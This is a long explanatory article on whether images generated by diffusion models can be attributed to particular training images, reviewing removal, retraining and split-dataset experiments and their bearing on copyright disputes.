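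Both side effects will usually make the picture change more than the missing image alone would, so a small radius is convincing evidence that an image had little influence. If a picture hardly changes when an image and half of the generator are removed together, the ensemble can produce nearly the same picture without that image. A large radius is much weaker evidence that any image was influential.

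The rate of decay is harder to interpret, because models trained on larger samples of the same kind of image agree more closely. Switching off half of them therefore changes the output less, regardless of how the influence of individual images changes. In the linear denoiser, the effect of removing one ordinary image from a set of n shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the typical difference between two denoisers trained on different samples of that size shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. If real ensembles behave similarly, the measured radius for large sets mostly reflects disagreement among the components, and the influence of an ordinary image falls even faster than the power law suggests.

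Shared components distort the rankings more than the radius. Two images that share ten of their eleven components will have nearly the same effect when removed, even if one shows a frog and the other a lorry. Some of the order in a ranking therefore comes from how the researchers assigned images to components.

One could measure the disturbance with the scheme's unused combinations. A set of 50,000 images uses only about 7% of the 705,432 available combinations. Switching off an unused one would halve the ensemble but leave every training image in at least one remaining component, so any change in the generated image would come from the switching off itself. Subtracting a typical change of this kind would give a fairer estimate of what each training image contributes.

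Dai and Gifford answered the objection by retraining models instead of ablating them. According to MIT, they trained 1,282 separate models and found the same decay, which is good evidence that ablation does not create the effect. But Kaptur adds that these models used small sets of handwritten digits. If each removal had its own model, the sets contained fewer than 1,300 digits in total, far fewer than the number of training images at which generated pictures become nearly unattributable.

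According to MIT, the decay persisted when the researchers removed a constant fraction of the training set, so it does not arise only because one image is a smaller share of a larger set. It also persisted when they fixed the number of passes through the data, and in models that respond to text prompts or to a requested category.

Gifford told MIT that this is the first "absolute" method, because it deletes every influence of the removed data. That is true of the components, but in the preprint the art models and some of the face models worked on compressed codes from a Stable Diffusion network, which switching off components doesn't affect. That network had trained on a vast collection that may have included some of the same images. For the faces, Dai and Gifford also trained their own compression network on separate photographs, which avoids the problem in the models that used it.

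### From no single source to no source

In an explanation for MIT, Dai argued that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, that piece did not affect the output. If the same is true of every other piece, removed one at a time, Dai reasoned, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them.

The words "any one of them" matter because removing images one at a time can hide the influence of a small group. Suppose a committee of seven passes a motion by five votes to two. The motion would still have passed if any one supporter had abstained, yet it passed because of those five people and not the other two. Similarly, the counterfactual radius would be small if a few redundant photographs supplied the lighthouse's lantern room, even though the rest of the training set contributed nothing to it.

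A small radius is therefore consistent with both answers. The picture may depend a little on the whole training set, or heavily on a small group of interchangeable images. A small radius rules out only the simplest version of the "closest images" view, in which one training image is indispensable.

Removing images in groups would settle the matter, and Dai and Gifford list the lack of combined removals as a limitation of the preprint. Their method is badly suited to such tests because each additional removal can switch off more of the model. In the six-image example, removing images 1 and 2 switches off components A, B and C, which also removes image 4 and leaves only one component. In an ensemble of 22 components, removing two images with unrelated combinations leaves five or six components on average, removing three leaves about three, and removing five leaves fewer than one.

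Groups that share a combination avoid this problem, which is why the researchers could remove people and artists. But the researchers have to choose the groups before training, and nobody knows which images will be closest to a generated picture until the model generates it. A possible compromise is to sort the training set into clusters of similar images beforehand and give each cluster its own combination. Removing the cluster nearest to a picture would come close to the first test in the thought experiment.

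The check that kept the removed fraction constant did remove larger groups from larger sets. Whether it is evidence about redundancy depends on what the groups contained. For example, each of the 190 random groups of digits contained about 316 images, but the other 189 groups contained many similar images.

Dai and Gifford conjecture that redundancy in the training set hides the influence of single images. Kaptur reports the prediction that, if they are right, deleting duplicates should make generated pictures easier to trace. Developers often delete duplicates already, to reduce memorisation. An experimenter could test the prediction by training two ensembles, one with the duplicates and one without, and comparing their radii.

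Some press reports dropped the restriction to single sources. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* (2026) called it impossible to draw a causal link between a particular work and a generated image, even when the image looks exactly like an artist's work. The Campin example is a counterexample, at least for a small training set. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggested that a model could lose all of Picasso's work and still produce something resembling a Picasso. That may be true if copies and parodies remain, as Dai said of Hockney's *A Bigger Splash*, but the resemblance would then come from those copies and parodies. Kaptur points out, about a similar example involving the *Mona Lisa*, that a model cannot render a specific painting it has no information about.

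### The gap to commercial models

The largest training set in these experiments had 162,770 images. Kaptur puts commercial training sets at around a billion, roughly 6,000 times as many. According to Gizmodo, the researchers think this difference makes commercial models far less attributable. If the power law continues to hold at that scale, they are right about the typical output.

There are reasons to be cautious about extending it that far. Commercial models are not usually built as ensembles of this kind. In Dai and Gifford's ensembles, each image is used to train only about half of the components, so if one component memorises it, averaging with the others dilutes the effect, which cannot happen in a single model. Dai and Gifford also used curated research datasets, whereas an image on the web may occur once or thousands of times. And commercial models do sometimes reproduce training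 images almost exactly. Kaptur gives the researchers' own figure of about one output in a million. That is too few to affect an average radius, but those outputs may include many of the pictures that people sue over.

According to MIT, it is still unknown whether the same decay occurs in large language models. Kaptur thinks it might, because redundancy is a property of the data rather than the type of model.

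### What it means for copying disputes

The study appeared while several copyright cases were under way, including one that Disney, NBCUniversal and DreamWorks brought against the image generator Midjourney in 2025. Dai told Semafor that "we might have to rethink what intellectual property means".

The most direct legal argument concerns access, because a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant had access to the work to prove copying. Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributable pictures may get around this requirement, because a model could generate them without access to any particular training image. But in a real dispute over training data, the developer did have access, since the work was in the training set. The experiment shows that the model could have produced the picture without the work, and a court need not treat that as a lack of access.

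Dai told Yavuz that a company might use the argument to deny infringement, by removing the disputed image and showing that the output stays the same. He also found it ironic that, if training on people's data counts as infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". Yavuz notes that a company could still be liable for the training itself, even if claims about particular outputs fail.

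Gifford told MIT that these models are creative and do not simply copy, and that the findings raise questions about fair use, whether the outputs can be copyrighted, and how authors get paid. He also thinks companies should adopt the method to show that their outputs do not derive from individual people or works. According to Kaptur, a company would generate many pictures, measure the radius of each, and keep only those below a threshold. Kaptur objects that a model nobody can trace is "being presented as a compliance achievement".

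Duplicate images are also a technical problem for the proposal. Suppose a photograph occurs ten times in the training set and the model has memorised it. Removing any one of the files changes nothing, because the other nine remain, so a near-perfect copy could pass the test as unattributable. To prevent this, the developer would have to find all the copies before training and assign them to the same components, and any copies the search missed could still cause the same error.

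The law professor James Grimmelmann draws a narrower conclusion, telling MIT that the study gives reason to think attribution will fail for "interesting models", so technologists and courts will need other ways to assess copying. On this view, neither side can rely on attribution, and whether a given picture is a copy remains an open question.

Kaptur advises artists to stop relying on side-by-side comparisons and to argue instead that generated images are destroying the market for their work, citing *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about books. Judge Chhabria wrote in that case that such harm will often decide whether a use is fair, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not developed that argument. The advice makes sense for pictures that only loosely resemble an artist's work. For a near-copy, a side-by-side comparison is still strong evidence, and a test that removes one image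 at a time does little to weaken it.

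## Removing or adding a whole artist, style or category

When a whole group of images is removed, none of them can substitute for the others. Dai and Gifford mostly removed small groups, such as one artist's work. Other researchers have removed much larger groups, such as every photograph of a car, which eliminates nearly all the training images that resemble a given picture.

### Leaving out one category at a time

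Leave-one-group-out retraining starts by dividing the training set into groups. Researchers train one model on everything, then train another from scratch for each group, leaving that group out. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, did this with CIFAR-10, whose ten categories have 5,000 images each. They generated 2,048 pictures with the full model and calculated how much each category influenced each picture:

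influence of a group = ELBO under the full model − ELBO under the model without the group

The ELBO (evidence lower bound) is a lower limit on the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a picture. It depends on how well the model denoises the picture across the noise levels, so a group has a large influence if removing it makes the model much worse at denoising the picture. Because all ten groups are the same size, differences in their influence can't come from the number of images removed.

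Training and scoring these models took about 208 hours on one GPU. The paper's method, GUDA, replaces each retrained model with a copy of the full model that has unlearned one group of training images. The unlearning method tested on MS COCO made a model unlearn the generated picture instead.

The program makes the model forget cars by adding noise to photographs of cars and training the model to denoise each one towards the ten closest images from other categories, weighted by the ideal denoiser's formula. It also penalises any change in how the model denoises images from the other categories. This takes 20 passes through the data, compared with 2,400 for retraining.

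A text-to-image model needs a different procedure. A model trained without a style's images would also be trained without their captions, so the remaining training images don't determine how it should respond to those captions. GUDA therefore trains the copy to respond to a prompt in the removed style as the full model would respond to the same subject in another style. Murata and colleagues tested this on a Stable Diffusion model they had trained further on 60 artistic styles, with 400 images of each. They left out 16 styles, one at a time, and scored 320 pictures, using prompts that described the styles without naming them.

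The table shows how often each method chose the same most influential group as leave-one-group-out retraining.

| Method | CIFAR-10 categories | Artistic styles |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 73% | 46% |
| Diffusion Attribution Score | 72% | not tested |
| Average CLIP similarity to the group | 66% | 34% |
| D-TRAK | 61% | not tested |
| TRAK | 12% | not tested |
| Unlearning the generated picture | not tested | 5% |
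| Chance | 10% | 6% |

CLIP similarity does far better here than at ranking single CIFAR-10 images, where its LDS was only 0.03. Picking the right category usually requires only recognising that a picture shows a car, for example, rather than identifying which of the 5,000 car images mattered. Still, for about a third of the pictures, the category with the highest CLIP similarity was not the one whose removal did the most damage.

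Some of that disagreement probably comes from noise in the ELBO itself. Murata and colleagues also compared the same retrained models using a more direct estimate of each picture's probability. This estimate and the ELBO agreed on the most influential category for only 68% of pictures, less often than GUDA agreed with the ELBO. Under the direct estimate, GUDA's score fell to 65% and CLIP similarity's to 59%. GUDA still did better than similarity, but neither figure can be read as an error rate.

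Murata and colleagues argue that adding up the influence of single images fails for groups, but on CIFAR-10, averaging the Diffusion Attribution Score over each category did almost as well as GUDA. It took 35 hours, compared with two for GUDA. The 5% for unlearning the generated picture is a little unfair to that method, because they ran it on only 20 of the 400 images in each style. Every method ranked poorly below the top position. GUDA's correlation with the full ranking was about 0.27 for categories and 0.24 for styles.

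These percentages don't show how much of a picture came from its most influential group, because one group always ranks first, even if all ten matter about equally. Removing all 5,000 cars also can't show whether the cars most like the picture mattered more than the rest, because a model trained without cars learns neither the details of particular cars nor what cars look like in general.

### Adding images to a finished model

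Researchers can also isolate a group by leaving it out at first and adding it later. Wang, Efros and colleagues did this with customised versions of Stable Diffusion. They added a single photograph of an object, such as an acorn squash, to each of 6,930 models, and a small set of artworks in one style, usually about seven, to each of more than 11,000 others. Each model took about six minutes to train and learned to associate the new images with a made-up word, which the researchers could use in prompts such as "a tattoo of V* building".

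They then mixed the added images with a million random pictures from a web collection of the kind Stable Diffusion was trained on, and ranked them all by similarity to a generated picture. In a random ranking, a given added image would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing in the top ten. The added photograph of an object ranked in the top ten 19% to 55% of the time, depending on the feature space used to measure similarity. For styles, 17% to 23% of the added artworks did. General-purpose networks such as DINO and CLIP did better than one designed to detect copies and another designed to describe artistic style.

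Similarity can therefore pick out an image known to have influenced a picture, even from a very large collection. But the researchers had dropped object categories for which the customised model didn't reproduce the added object faithfully. This makes sense for a clean benchmark, but it leaves out cases in which an image influences a picture without resembling it, and a similarity search would miss those cases.

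They also tested whether the results carry over to larger, more varied training sets by adding 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 unrelated photographs from MS COCO instead of one object or style. With up to 100 photographs, the feature spaces that had done well on the original benchmark tended to do well again, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. With 1,000, the correlation fell to 0.10. The searches also found far fewer of the added photographs. The best feature space found a single added photograph about 30% of the time, but when ten or more were added, no feature space found more than about 5% of them.

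It's hard to tell whether similarity failed to identify the sources here or the test labelled the wrong images as sources. The test counts all 1,000 photographs as sources of every picture the model makes, but a picture of a bus may depend heavily on one of them and hardly at all on the other 999. A good method should then rank most of them low. The same problem is much larger in ordinary training on billions of images, where there isn't even a short list of images that received extra training. The researchers acknowledge that the original training images also influence the results.

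### Learning to paint after training on photographs

The original training images matter especially for the style models. One of the benchmark's examples adds paintings by Alfred Sisley. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, counted 12,984 images in Sisley's style in the collection used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. A dozen more of his paintings may improve the model's imitation of his style, but they don't explain why it can imitate him at all.

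Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, started with a model trained on almost no images of art. They took a collection of photographs, removed images whose captions or CLIP scores suggested art, and trained a text-to-image model from scratch on the remaining 9.1 million. They also trained its compression network on these photographs and replaced the usual CLIP text encoder with one trained only on text. The text encoder's training data may therefore have included descriptions of Cubism, but the photographs probably included no Cubist paintings. By comparison, they estimate that about a third of the images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, or more than 191 million, contain art.

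They then chose 17 artists and, for each, trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, on 9 to 50 of the artist's paintings. With an adapter, the model could paint new scenes in that artist's style. Crowd workers compared its pictures with reference paintings and preferred its style to Stable Diffusion's 76% of the time. This comparison favored the adapted model, because it had just trained on the paintings, while Stable Diffusion received only the artist's name. When the researchers gave Stable Diffusion the same kind of adapter, crowd workers rated the two models about equally.

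So the hundreds of millions of artworks in Stable Diffusion's training set gave it little advantage over the model trained on photographs once both had been trained on the same few paintings. The artworks did help with StyleAligned, a technique that transfers the style of a reference image without further training. Its style score was 0.47 with Stable Diffusion but only 0.22 with the model trained on photographs. Training on a lot of art apparently lets a model pick up a style from an example that it would otherwise need to train on.

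This experiment comes closest to separating what the paintings and the photographs each contribute to a picture. The paintings supply its specific look, such as one artist's brushwork and palette, which the model could not have learned from the photographs. The photographs give the model a general ability to draw, including what people, rivers and buildings look like and how to arrange them to suit a prompt. It could not have learned this from about 20 paintings alone, since diffusion models trained on so few images mostly copy them. In the thought experiment's terms, the picture needs both the few images that share its style and many others.

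Stable Diffusion and the photograph model were trained on very different collections, yet both could use the same paintings to imitate the same artist. The general ability to draw therefore doesn't seem to depend on any particular photographs, although Ren and colleagues didn't test this by removing some of them. The paintings are much harder to replace, because another artist's work would have given a different style.

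Ren and colleagues also looked for the sources of individual pictures, using the similarity search developed for the customised models. The five best matches for a picture in Picasso's style were all paintings, while the best matches for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein were photographs. They take this as evidence that both collections contributed. They are probably right, but the search is weak evidence because it measures only resemblance.

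The result also means that artists get less protection from keeping their work out of a training set. As Ren and colleagues point out, anyone with a few examples can add the style to the model afterwards.

### How many images it takes to imitate someone

Verma and colleagues estimated how many images of a person, or of an artist's work, a model needs in its original training set before it can imitate them. They call this number the imitation threshold. The ideal experiment would be to train many models, each on a different number of Van Gogh paintings, for example, and find the number at which his style becomes recognisable. They estimate that this would cost about $10 million for one artist with up to 100,000 images.

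Instead, they compared different people within the same trained model. For each of four groups (celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists), they chose 400 names, some with no training images and others with tens of thousands. They generated 1,000 pictures per name and used a face-recognition or art-style network to measure how closely the pictures resembled the real images. They then sorted the names by number of training images and looked for the point where the average resemblance jumped.

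| Model | Images in its training collection | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early latent diffusion model | 400 million | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

Three hundred images are about one eight-millionth of the 2.3 billion in the training set. Without roughly that many examples of an artist's work, the model could not reliably reproduce the artist's style, despite everything else it had learned. A recognisable likeness thus depends on a tiny part of the training set, but on far more than one image.

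The exact numbers are less certain. When Verma and colleagues repeated the calculation on random selections of names, the threshold for celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1 was 399, give or take 85. An earlier version of the paper, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), put the threshold for classical artists in the same model at 112, compared with 304 now. The newer version bases the resemblance score on only the ten most similar training images instead of all of them, which may explain part of the increase.

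People's judgements of whether the imitation had succeeded broadly support the threshold. Fifteen participants rated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their judgements matched the threshold's prediction 82.5% of the time. One art expert judged 20 art styles and agreed with the prediction 95% of the time.

Verma and colleagues also added new people to a finished model and found that it needed about 250 images of each. This is reasonably close to the estimates for politicians in their final table, which are 284 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 302 for 1.5. The earlier version of the paper gave an estimate of 234, which was closer to 250.

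These figures are all much higher than the 9 to 50 paintings in Ren's experiment, or the single photograph used for many of the customised models. Those methods concentrate training on the new images, so the threshold depends on the training procedure as well as the style.

How well a model imitates a person also depends on the images themselves. The method assumes that every image of a person contributes equally, but Stable Diffusion imitated the television personality Cacee Cobb poorly despite having 706 images of her. Only six of them showed her alone. The researchers suggest that when several people appear in a picture, the model has trouble learning which face belongs to the name.

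### When a removed style survives

Removing a group tests its influence only if the whole group is gone, and captions are an unreliable way to find it. The actress Thandiwe Newton appeared to have 172 images in the training data, too few for the model to imitate her, but it imitated her quite well. Another 12,177 images were under an earlier spelling of her name, Thandie, so removing every match for the current spelling would have left almost all of her pictures in place. Removing images by caption also deletes unrelated ones, because on average only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a person or artist showed that person or the artist's work.

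Filtering by appearance also misses some art. Ren and colleagues checked 10,000 images by hand before filtering and found 315 that contained art. In a similar sample after filtering, they found about 70, which suggests that roughly 65,000 remained in the full collection. None of the 70 was a painting, but the sample is too small to rule out a couple of thousand paintings among 9.1 million images. The researchers add that photographers make artistic choices about light and composition, so a model can learn something about style from photographs alone.

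A style can also remain in parts of the model that researchers don't retrain. As in the ArtBench retraining test, each model in the GUDA style experiment started from Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on Cubist art. The retrained models therefore show only how much the 400 added Cubist images contributed, which may be far less than the contribution of all the Cubist art used in training.

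Murata and colleagues tested one form of leakage by putting 5% of CIFAR-10's images in the wrong groups, so removing the car group left 250 cars behind. GUDA's agreement with retraining fell from 73% to 67%. Because the retrained models used the same faulty groups, the test shows that GUDA can still predict the effect of an incomplete removal, but it doesn't measure how much the leftover cars reduced that effect.

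The imitation thresholds give a rough idea of how thorough a removal would have to be. Verma and colleagues counted 95,682 images in Monet's style in the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.1. Removing 99% of them would leave about 957, around three times the estimated threshold for classical artists. A model retrained on the remaining data could probably still produce images in Monet's style, which could be misread as evidence that Monet's paintings had not influenced the original model.

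## Training two models on entirely different images

No matter how many images researchers remove from a training set, the remaining ones could explain whatever stays the same in the generated image. The last of the four models in the thought experiment avoids this problem because it trains only on different images of the same kind.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues ran this experiment with faces in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023). They shrank the CelebA photographs to 80 × 80 pixels, discarded near-duplicates and drew two sets with no photograph in common. They trained a separate denoiser with 7.6 million weights on each set, gave both denoisers the same noise and compared the resulting faces. They repeated this with sets ranging from one photograph to 100,000.

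### From copies to a shared new face

With up to 100 photographs per set, each model reproduced one of its own training photographs almost exactly, so the two models generated different people from the same noise. With 1,000, each generated face still resembled a particular training photograph, but parts of the face were distorted. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly the same face. The two faces were much more like each other than like any photograph in either set.

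The networks' denoising errors also changed with the size of the training set. A network trained on one or ten photographs removed noise very well from those photographs but badly from new ones. A network trained on 100,000 photographs did equally well on both.

Training two models on different images is a stronger test than training both on the same ones, because models with no training image in common can't produce matching outputs by copying the same image. When Zhang and colleagues trained various networks on the same small set, the networks produced closely matching outputs from a given seed, but only because they had all come close to the ideal denoiser and copied the same training image.

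The small sets also suggest that a model trained on only the 100 images closest to the target, as in the thought experiment, would copy them. These sets of 100 were ordinary faces, not chosen for their resemblance to a particular picture, but there is little reason to think that similar images would be harder to copy. Models trained on 100 photographs of bedrooms combined parts of their training images, so a small set can at least produce new arrangements of existing material.

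In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, Pavlova and Wei (2025) added a little noise to a face and used a model trained on ten other faces to remove it. The result was far from the original face. When they added noise to this result and removed it again, the picture barely changed. They interpret this to mean that the first pass turned the new face into one of the ten training faces and the second pass returned to it. A model trained on only the 100 closest images would therefore be unlikely to reproduce the target.

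The number of training images needed to prevent copying also depends on the network. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) describes slightly different networks trained on the same 1,000 CelebA faces. Some generated new faces, but one generated exact copies because each output pixel could depend on too large an area of the noisy image. Larger pictures also need more training images, though Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that going from 80 to 160 pixels required far fewer extra images than going from 40 to 80.

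The researchers attribute the agreement between their models partly to the networks' design. They found that a trained denoiser breaks a noisy image into wavy patterns that follow its contours and fill its smooth areas, then keeps the strong patterns and suppresses the weak ones. To test how much the network depends on these patterns, they scrambled the pixels of 100,000 face photographs, all in the same way. Scrambling loses no information, because anyone who knows the rule can reverse it, but a network trained on the scrambled faces denoised much less well. The network itself therefore shapes part of a generated image, independently of any training image, a point that neither side of the debate usually mentions.

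### Repeating the experiment

Wang and colleagues trained face models on two separate sets of 30,000 photographs, using both a convolutional network and a transformer. The same seed gave similar faces even across the two kinds of network. At every set size they tested, two transformers produced more closely matching images than two convolutional networks did. The researchers repeated the comparison with churches, bedrooms and the more varied photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

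They measured the distance from each generated picture to the nearest photograph in the model's own training set and to the nearest in the other model's set. With 1,000 training photographs or fewer, the nearest photograph in the model's own set was much closer. With 3,000 or more, they found no statistical difference between the two distances. At least by pixel distance, then, a model trained on enough faces was no more likely to generate a picture close to a similar face it had trained on than to an equally similar face it had not.

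As the training sets grew, the two models' pictures became more alike mainly in their strongest patterns, such as broad light and shade. In the weaker patterns, which carry finer detail, the pictures differed as much as before or more. This is probably in part because models trained on few images produce smooth faces, with little detail that could differ. But the remaining difference also means that "nearly the same face" describes the pictures' broad appearance better than their details, where the influence of particular photographs would be easiest to see.

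As a control, they sorted the photographs by how much of one strong pattern each contained, and trained separate models on the top, middle and bottom of the range. They also built a set from the two extremes, which varied more than the middle set. Although all these sets contained faces, the same seed now gave visibly different pictures from different models, especially between the top and the bottom. The differences were larger than those between models trained on random sets of the same size.

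Wang and colleagues attribute this to the sets' different averages and covariances, but the control does not fully isolate those statistics. If the pattern were brightness, for example, a training set of the darkest photographs would have a darker average, but it would also lack close neighbours of any bright face. Either difference could have changed the generated image.

### How long the models train

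Whether two models trained on different images generate the same pictures depends on training time as well as the size of the training set. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained two models on separate sets of only 2,048 faces and compared their pictures throughout training. Early on, the models generated nearly identical faces. Later, their pictures diverged, and each model's became more like its own training photographs.

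They also trained networks with about half a billion weights on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. As with much smaller networks, the training time before copying began grew in proportion to the number of images. By the end of training, 1% of the pictures generated by the network trained on the largest set were copies, compared with 100% for the smaller sets. A large network can therefore make new pictures for a while before it starts copying, even if it has more than enough capacity to copy.

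According to Favero and colleagues, the two face models diverged when copying began. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues found that models can start to diverge earlier, without any copying. They trained 15 models on sets of 1,024 small greyscale faces and compared them in pairs. The models' outputs were most alike after roughly 620 passes through the data. The error on new faces kept falling until about 1,330 passes, when a developer would normally stop training. By then, the pictures from two paired models often differed noticeably, and some had features that closely resembled those of the nearest training photograph.

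The usual test for copying compares a generated picture's distances to its two nearest training images. It failed to detect most of this partial copying, and classified fewer than one picture in a thousand as a copy. A picture can have a mouth or hairline copied from its nearest training image and still be far from the test's threshold.

The explanation, worked out on artificial data, is that a network learns coarse features before fine ones. A small training set contains enough information to determine the coarse features, so different sets lead to the same result. It doesn't contain enough to determine the finest features, so for those the network relies increasingly on its particular training examples, even while its general performance improves. This phase was long with 5,000 artificial sequences and shorter with 12,000. With 70,000, the bias towards the training data became negligible.

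This makes it harder to divide models into those that copy and those that have learned general rules. A model can make new faces, perform well on photographs from outside its training set, and still give extra weight to the closest training images. The effect may be small for faces when there are tens of thousands of photographs, but even a large collection can contain only a few examples of some fine detail. Garnier-Brun and colleagues did not test large text-to-image models, so how far this applies to such models is unknown.

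### The noise added along the way

The original face experiment used a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, and both models received the same sequence of noise. Emmerling and colleagues tested the same models, each trained on 100,000 faces, and found that this injected noise determines the face far more than the starting noise does. The comparison is still sound, since any test of two models should give them the same input, but the shared noise might make the models look more alike than they are. If it can erase a difference in starting noise, it might also erase small differences that arise between the models later.

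Other experiments rule this out as the full explanation. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also trained two networks on separate sets of 20,000 bedroom photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They used a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise after the start, and the networks still generated nearly identical bedrooms. Wang and colleagues also used a deterministic sampler.

Emmerling and colleagues also trained two models on only 500 photographs of butterflies each and gave them the same injected noise. The models generated very similar butterflies. This is more surprising than their first result, because the earlier work with faces suggests that models trained on so few images should copy them and therefore generate different images.

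Short training is a likely reason. The butterfly models made only 50 passes through their 500 photographs, or about 25,000 examples. The face models trained on 1,024 photographs had processed about 635,000 examples when they agreed most, and they still weren't copying. The researchers describe the butterfly models as weak, with early estimates that remained full of noise. These models had probably learned what butterflies have in common but little about any particular one.

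The butterfly result therefore doesn't show that 500 images are enough to train a good model that is independent of its training set. But it does weaken one interpretation of the earlier experiment, that agreement alone shows a model has trained on enough images. Two models can agree because both have learned a lot about the subject or because both have learned very little. To tell which, researchers also need to check that the generated images are good and that the models denoise new images well. The models trained on 100,000 faces passed both checks.

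### Where the two models part

Even those models don't always produce the same image from the same noise. In one example from Kadkhodaie and colleagues, they produced two different faces. The models' estimates matched at first and diverged about halfway through. Emmerling and colleagues found that the final image is most sensitive to changes in the injected noise at this same stage. A small difference between two training sets can then determine which face appears, and removing a few images from one set might have the same effect.

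Pavlova and Wei repeated the experiment with two sets of 100,000 faces and three training objectives, and got the same agreement. But they also found another kind of disagreement close to the end of the process. They added various amounts of noise to 200 photographs and compared the directions in which the two models would move each one. The directions were very similar at high noise, but at a noise level of 0.001, where the added noise is practically invisible, their average cosine similarity was only 0.55.

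The outputs still looked alike because there is very little left to change at such a low noise level. The sampler in the original face experiment also stopped at a noise level of 0.05, so it never used the range below that, where the models disagreed most.

The models may disagree at low noise simply because each makes different errors. The evidence doesn't suggest that each pulls the picture towards its own training photographs. When Pavlova and Wei measured how well a model trained on 100,000 faces removed small amounts of noise, it did about as well on new photographs as on its training photographs. At a noise level of 0.05 it barely improved either kind, and below that it made both worse.

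### What it means to replace every image

In the face experiment, all 100,000 training photographs changed and the generated face stayed nearly the same. No photograph or group of photographs from the first set was therefore necessary for that face, including the hundred that looked most like it. Experiments that remove one image, one artist or even 4,000 photographs at a time change much less of the training set.

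This result also makes it harder to justify paying the owners of the closest images. Suppose two companies train models on separate collections, and both models generate the same face. A similarity search would credit one group of photographers in the first collection and a different group in the second. It is hard to say that either group's photographs determined the picture when a model trained without them generated the same face.

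But an image can be replaceable and still have influence, because a random split practically guarantees that the second set has look-alikes of its own, which may have the same effect. If each of the 100 photographs in a large collection that are closest to a generated face is equally likely to land in either half, each half will usually get between 40 and 60 of them, and the chance that one half gets none is negligible. The two halves of CelebA may be even more alike, because the collection has about 20 photographs of each person, and discarding near-duplicates doesn't remove other photographs of the same celebrity. Unless the researchers kept each person's photographs together, most celebrities would have appeared in both sets. The faces that Wang and colleagues used come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where the same person should appear repeatedly less often, so repeated people cannot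 explain all of the agreement.

The retraining tests on MS COCO are consistent with this reading. Removing the photographs closest to a picture damaged it more than removing random ones, but the missing photographs weren't replaced. In the face experiment, the closest photographs were replaced with similar ones, and the model still generated the picture. Both results make sense if a picture needs similar training images but no particular ones.

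These results also make sense if the closest images matter little for faces and the generated face depends mostly on the average and covariance that the two sets share. To separate these explanations, researchers could generate a face with two models trained on 30,000 photographs each, remove the 300 photographs closest to it from each set, and retrain the models. Removing 1% of the photographs would hardly change the average or the covariance, so a theory based on those statistics predicts nearly the same face. If the face changed much more than after removing 300 random photographs from each set, the closest photographs must have affected it in ways that the average and covariance don't capture.

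### Faces, bedrooms and rare subjects

Faces suit this kind of experiment unusually well. Each CelebA picture shows one face near the centre, and the dataset is so large that almost any ordinary combination of features has close matches in both halves. Bedrooms vary more, but they share a small number of layouts and contain much the same furniture. CIFAR-100 has a hundred categories, but each one still has hundreds of photographs.

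If only two photographs exist of the unusual lighthouse with the crooked green lantern room, however, a random split puts both in the same half about half the time, and a model trained on the other half cannot learn what the lantern room looks like. With ten photographs, both halves would almost always get some, but perhaps too few to learn from.

Splitting a collection can leave both models unable to do something that a model trained on the whole collection could do. Released text-to-image models seem to need roughly 300 images of an artist's work before they can imitate the style. If a similar threshold applied, an artist with 400 works in the full collection would have about 200 in each half, so neither model could imitate the artist. The two models would produce similar images, and a researcher might conclude that the artist's works made no difference, even though a model trained on the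 full collection could depend on them heavily.

Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, make the general point that two models can agree because both have missed the same part of the range of possible images. Their pictures can then be very similar while matching the data poorly.

Their mathematics shows how this can happen even without rare subjects. They consider artificial data in which every pattern has variance 1 except for one important pattern, which has variance 1 + β. Two linear models trained on separate samples begin to generate similar pictures once the number of images is comparable to the number of pixels. Whether the models detect the important pattern is a separate matter, and they begin to do so only when

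number of images ÷ number of pixels > 1/β²

If the pictures have 6,400 pixels, as in the face experiment, and β is 0.5, the models need more than 25,600 images to begin detecting the pattern. With 25,000 images, the formula for agreement already gives a similarity above 0.9 between their pictures, because the missing pattern is only one of 6,400 patterns and hardly affects the overall similarity. Maillard and Goldt found the same gap between agreement and detection in face models they trained and in pictures from the models of Kadkhodaie and colleagues.

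Random seeds also rarely produce unusual subjects. Wang and colleagues averaged one of their main comparisons over 512 seeds. If a subject appears in one training image out of 10,000, and a model generates it about as often, there is only about a 5% chance that any of the 512 seeds produces it. The average agreement could be very high even if the two models generated completely different images of that subject.

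People using a commercial generator can request a rare subject in the prompt, but the models in these face and bedroom experiments don't take prompts. A comparable test would split a captioned collection in two, keep all the images of certain people, buildings or artists in one half, train a model on each half, and prompt both models with those names. The two models would probably produce similar images of an ordinary face in soft light, but only the model trained on photographs of the crooked green lantern room could be expected to depict it accurately.

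## Near-copies in the output of released models

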